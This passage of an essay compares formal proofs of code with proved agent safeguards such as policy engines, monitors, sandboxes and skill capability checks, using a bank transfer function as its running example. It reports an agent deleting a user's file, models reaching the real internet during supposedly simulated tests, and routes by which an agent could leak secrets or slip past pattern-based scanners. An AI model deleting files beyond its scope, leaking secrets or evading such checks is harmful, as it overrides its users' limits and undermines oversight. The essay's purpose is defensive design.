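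It is also unclear how well people catch such mistakes. Vatsa and colleagues' system lets a language model act as the reviewer, and they have not yet evaluated it with human reviewers. In a study of 14 people, participants preferred its policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 answers, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong statement.

The hardest case is a model that deliberately leaves the same gap in both the rule and the constraint. A person can make this more difficult for the model by choosing test cases, including near misses like `eve@evilbank.example`, before it writes anything.

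## The two routes compared on the same failures

The bank developer's agent writes the transfer function and is not allowed to delete anything outside its project folder. The developer could use proved code, proved agent components, or both. Comparing these choices on six failures shows what each would prevent.

### A wrong balance

Suppose the agent writes a function that takes `m` from the payer but adds only `m - 1` to the payee. The prover rejects this function because the specification requires the payee's balance to rise by `m`. The guarantee assumes that the specification covers every balance and that the compiler works correctly. Unverified callers can still break the precondition, for example by passing the same account as both payer and payee.

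A proved permission check can't catch the mistake, because the agent is allowed to write to `transfer.py` and the check doesn't analyze what the code does. But the check could enforce a rule, like the one for passing tests, that the code can be deployed only after the prover has accepted its current version.

Agents can also look for such errors in existing code. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a free model trained to write Lean proofs. In one experiment, Aeneas translated Rust programs into Lean, and Leanstral inferred each program's purpose and wrote properties the program should satisfy. The model made four attempts to prove each property and, if they all failed, four attempts to disprove it. Across 57 repositories, this process flagged 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to real bugs, five of them previously unreported.

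One bug, which could easily have occurred in banking software, was in a function for decoding signed numbers. The function added 1 to its input, and when the input is the largest 64-bit number, the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits. A debug build crashes on that input, while a release build continues with corrupted data.

### A correct function for the wrong request

The other 36 properties that Leanstral flagged didn't point to real bugs. Presumably the model had often guessed wrongly what the programmers intended.

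The bank's agent can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the developer asks for transfers only when the payer "has enough money", meaning after pending card payments are subtracted. The agent writes `m <= b[s]`, which ignores pending payments. A customer with 100 in the account and 80 in pending payments can then transfer 50 and end up 30 overdrawn when the card payments go through, even though the function meets its specification.

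Neither route stops this, because neither a prover nor a policy engine has the bank's definition of "enough". A person who reads the precondition next to an example with a pending payment has a good chance of noticing. De Moura accepts that proof doesn't settle who decides what "correct" means, but argues that a public specification at least lets people see and dispute the answer, which they can't easily do when it is only in the code.

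### Deleted files outside the project

In *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), the programming-language designer Erik Meijer reports that Claude Code deleted one of his files when his attention slipped while he was preparing slides. If the bank's agent deletes the photographs in this way, a proof about the transfer function is irrelevant.

A proved component can prevent the deletion if every deletion passes through it. For the agent's own file tool, a few verified lines of code that compute the real path are enough. For shell commands and test suites, the developer needs a monitor like Tether and must trust the monitor's translation of the operating system's record.

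Even a perfect monitor doesn't protect the project folder itself, where the agent can delete the only copy of last week's work without breaking the rule. Backups protect against that better than a more elaborate policy would.

### A secret sent through a permitted channel

Suppose the agent is permitted to post to a public issue tracker. It reads a configuration file that contains the database password and pastes the file into a bug report. A Cedar policy that checks only the tool and the destination allows the post.

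Tether's proved policy would stop the leak at the first step, because it denies any read that would show secret data to the language model. This assumes that someone labelled the file Secret and that the monitor detected every earlier copy of it. A password in an unlabelled file would still leak.

The transfer function could also leak data, for instance by writing account numbers to a log that many employees can read. A postcondition about balances doesn't forbid this. Developers can prove that a program keeps data secret, as Google DeepMind did for part of Signal, but they have to state that property separately.

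### A race in the harness

If a cancellation arrives while the harness is saving a result, the record can end up with two answers. Model checking finds this error if the formal model divides the work into the same steps as the code. It does not check anything the formal model omits, such as a second tool call that shares the record.

In *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration*, Phoenix recommends TLA+ for this layer because the orchestration software is deterministic and the language model isn't. "Deterministic" is a fair description of the harness's individual steps, but the order in which key presses and tool results arrive varies from run to run.

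A proof about the transfer function doesn't cover the harness, and it may not prevent a race in the bank's own server either. Suppose account A holds 100, and B and C are empty. Two requests arrive together, one to send 30 to B and one to send 40 to C. Both calls start from the same balances:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either request | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Result of the transfer to B | 70 | 30 | 0 |
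| Result of the transfer to C | 60 | 0 | 40 |

If the server saves the result for B and then the result for C, the second save erases the payment to B. Both calls meet the specification, and the total is still 100. To rule this out, the bank needs a database transaction around the call or a proof about the server that handles simultaneous requests.

### A sandbox connected to the internet by mistake

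In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had given Claude models real internet access during cybersecurity tests whose instructions described a simulation.

If someone makes a similar mistake with the bank's sandbox, a proof that the sandbox enforces its settings doesn't help, because the settings are wrong. The theorem has to include the settings the bank actually loads and show that they leave no route to the internet. A solver could check this, much as Cedar's analysis checks policies, but it would miss any connection absent from the network description.

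A proved monitor outside the sandbox could also block the traffic if all of it passes through the monitor and the policy lists the permitted sites. But if the policy's author believed the network was simulated, the policy might permit everything. A monitor proved correct under the assumption that every target is simulated could still allow an attack on a real company.

Before each run, a script inside the sandbox can check for outside access by trying to reach an outside address, and stop the run if it gets a reply. A reply proves that the sandbox is open, but the script may get no reply even when it is open. The proved transfer function makes no difference in this case.

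### Meijer's proposal to prove each plan first

*Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes that an agent write its plan as a program instead of ever acting directly. A verifier would have to prove the program safe before anything ran. Courts presume people innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Meijer reverses the presumption for agents because rejecting a safe plan does little harm and the agent can write another.

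His main example is a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. Under his scheme, the dealer writes down a lowest price for each model, and a solver searches for any deal that the chatbot's plan allows and the price rules forbid. The same approach works for the bank's files, where R is the project folder:

{p : the plan may delete p} ⊆ {p : real(p) lies inside R}

The plan is safe if the solver finds no path in the first set that is missing from the second. Meijer would detect leaks in a similar way, by searching the plan for a route from secret data to an outside destination.

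Checking an agent's whole plan before it runs prevents a plan that fails verification from starting. A policy engine that checks each call may instead refuse the fifth of ten steps and leave the work half done. This difference matters most for tools whose effects nobody can undo, a risk Meijer also emphasises in *Guardians of the Agents*.

The approach suits a sales chatbot better than a coding agent. A coding agent often can't plan its next edit until it has seen the test results, so it would need a new plan and a new proof every few steps. It would also still need a sandbox or a monitor to run the bank's tests, which are in Python. Meijer considers Python impossible to reason about, because merely importing a module can run code and even change what addition does.

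The bank would also have to write its rules in formal logic. Meijer's design automatically translates the user's request into a specification, so the agent could still prove that its plan meets a specification that misstates what the user meant by "enough money". Unlimited retries are also risky because they give the model many chances to find a plan that exploits a gap in the rules.

### What each route requires

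| | Proved code | Proved components |
|---|---|---|
| What is proved | For every permitted input, the program behaves as specified | For every sequence of proposed actions, the component keeps to its rules |
| Who writes the specification | The developer, or an agent whose work a person reviews; some projects start from a standard or existing tests | The component's makers write the general rules, and its users write the policies |
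| How often the proof must be redone | After a change to the program or specification, and for machine code also after a compiler change | After a change to the component; a new policy needs a new analysis, but a new language model doesn't |
| Run-time cost | None from the proof itself | About 10 microseconds for a Cedar decision; 0.4 to 1 second for a shell call in Flowsh, which has no proofs but works much like Tether |
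| Trusted base | The proof checker or solver, and usually the compiler, runtime and hardware | The same, plus the software that reports the agent's actions, and the absence of any path around the component |
| Maturity of the tools | Good for short functions and for ruling out crashes; larger programs still need expert help | Cedar is in commercial use, Tether is a research prototype, and proofs about agent frameworks cover only a formal model of a small one |

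The biggest practical difference may be how often people have to redo the proofs. An agent can rewrite the transfer function every day, while the permission check may stay the same for months. In the slides *Lean*, de Moura calls the burden of maintaining proofs "real and unavoidable" but argues that it stays manageable.

His example is SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library. Its engineers keep adding optimisations for particular processors, and the team adapts the proofs to the new code. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," one of them says in slides from Lean. The slides also describe a project in which Claude repaired proofs about a safety check for the programming language Move. The repairs took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, though people still had to supply the new proof strategies.

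Google's Anneal tries to make proofs part of everyday programming. Rust's compiler prevents memory errors in ordinary code but not in blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers usually justify their work in a comment. With Anneal, they write the justification as a formal condition. A fast division function, for example, can require that the divisor isn't zero and that it divides the number exactly:

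```
requires(nonzero): rhs != 0
requires(divides): self % rhs == 0
```

Anneal then rejects a call that divides 1 by 0. Developers can run it as often as they run the compiler's checks, so the proofs don't fall behind the code. Google's coding agent Antigravity has written unsafe Rust and proved it sound with Anneal. But Anneal's README calls it "pre-alpha" and warns that many things in it are "broken or unsound", so a successful check isn't yet a reliable guarantee. Programmers must also state as axioms how any C or assembly code behaves.

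Mistral AI reports that its model Leanstral proved how fast insertion and deletion run in a real implementation of AVL trees, which are search trees that keep themselves balanced. Both operations take time proportional to the logarithm of the tree's size, and the proof used 2.7 million tokens. The result shows that developers can include speed in what they prove, which the round-trip theorem for lean-zip did not cover.

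Meijer finds Lean too complicated for checking plans and prefers simple rules that a solver can check automatically. De Moura prefers Lean because its feedback is more detailed, and he objects that updating a solver can break old proofs.

Broken proofs are a serious problem for a large library, whose proofs people must maintain for years, but they matter less for Meijer's plans, which an agent can discard and rewrite. The difference in speed may also disappear. In preliminary results from Lean's slides, Velvet, a verifier built in Lean that works like Dafny, was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

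### Which jobs suit which route

De Moura wants the software that everything else depends on to be formally verified, starting with cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, parsers, and compilers and their runtimes. For the database SQLite, he would like a proof that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data. Developers would first verify existing code and later rebuild these layers in Lean. Anyone could then reuse the verified components and check their proofs, whichever company made them.

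Parsers and cryptography are good candidates for proved code because they stay in use for years, face attackers, and often follow a published standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning an algorithm's standard into a formal specification and proving that the Rust code meets it. Financial rules are suitable too, because a wrong limit or rounding rule costs money and the correct one is usually written down, though the bank still has to define terms such as "enough money".

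De Moura also argues that components proved against a shared specification are guaranteed to work together, but this guarantee covers only what the specification includes. A payment disappeared in the example of the two simultaneous transfers even though each transfer met its specification.

Proved components of the agent suit running shell commands, handling secrets and deploying code. The agent does these things itself, often with commands that nobody anticipated, and the damage can be irreversible. But the rules for these actions are short and apply to many tasks. For example, a ban on sending out passwords is the same whether the agent is writing a transfer function or a website.

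Neither route fully covers user interfaces. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what an engine must do, but no formula describes a comfortable seat. The bank could prove that the "Confirm" button always shows the correct amount, but not that customers will find the page clear.

Exploratory work is difficult for a different reason. The developer may not know what the program should do until a version is running, and may discard that version the same afternoon. Proving the code would be wasted effort, but a proved monitor can still protect the developer's other files.

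Keles is optimistic about formal verification but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties they proved about which program, and what they had to trust. When a few experts spent years on a system like seL4, their reputations and extensive peer review gave others reason to believe that the properties were worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, to far more than reviewers can examine.

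Keles also values tests because they produce bug reports, which a person can read and confirm. A proof makes a claim about every input, so a mistake in one definition can undermine the whole claim. De Moura, too, calls testing and proof complementary, but the two disagree about how much a proof adds when its specification has had little review. Audits have found faulty specifications, which supports Keles's caution.

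Pant (2026), who leads formal-verification teams at AWS, recommends that developers start with critical code and one concrete property they can explain. At the bank, the property could be that a transfer never changes a third person's balance.

### Parts of an agent that still lack a proof

An agent can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for particular jobs. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposed in May that a skill should come with a proof that it stays within its declared capabilities, such as reading files or contacting certain websites:

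capabilities used ⊆ capabilities declared

The proof combines three checks. An analysis of the scripts determines every effect they could have. The interface to the agent's tools rejects any call outside the declared list. A search looks for a session of up to about 100 calls in which something changes without a matching log entry.

In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages declares two capabilities, and the analysis shows that it also writes to a cache folder. After the owner declares this too, the final search takes a few seconds and finds no violation. The harness then stops prompting the user to approve irreversible actions on the list.

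Removing that safeguard makes errors in the checks more serious, and the published software is weaker than the theory. The theorem requires an analysis that never misses an effect, but the default version searches the scripts for text patterns. A pattern for `os.remove` can miss a script that builds the word "remove" from two pieces as it runs. The default version also tries sequences of calls one by one. Three capabilities and 100 calls give (3 + 1)¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, so the example needed the solver Z3 instead.

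Metere also calculates that a language model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, where |D| is the number of declared capabilities. For three capabilities, the limit is 2 bits. But this limit covers only the model's choice of capability, not the contents of a permitted upload, and a single upload could include the entire password file.

Several parts of the agent remain outside the proof even if all three checks work perfectly. Nothing is proved about the language model, so Metere treats it as an adversary that may request anything. The model can reveal a secret in an ordinary reply to the user, because a reply uses no declared capability. Another program can change a file after the harness approves an action but before it carries the action out. Someone can also pressure or trick the user into approving a harmful request.

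Metere also assumes that the harness is correct. Metere thinks building a verified one would be "straightforward but labour-heavy", and the published software doesn't include one.
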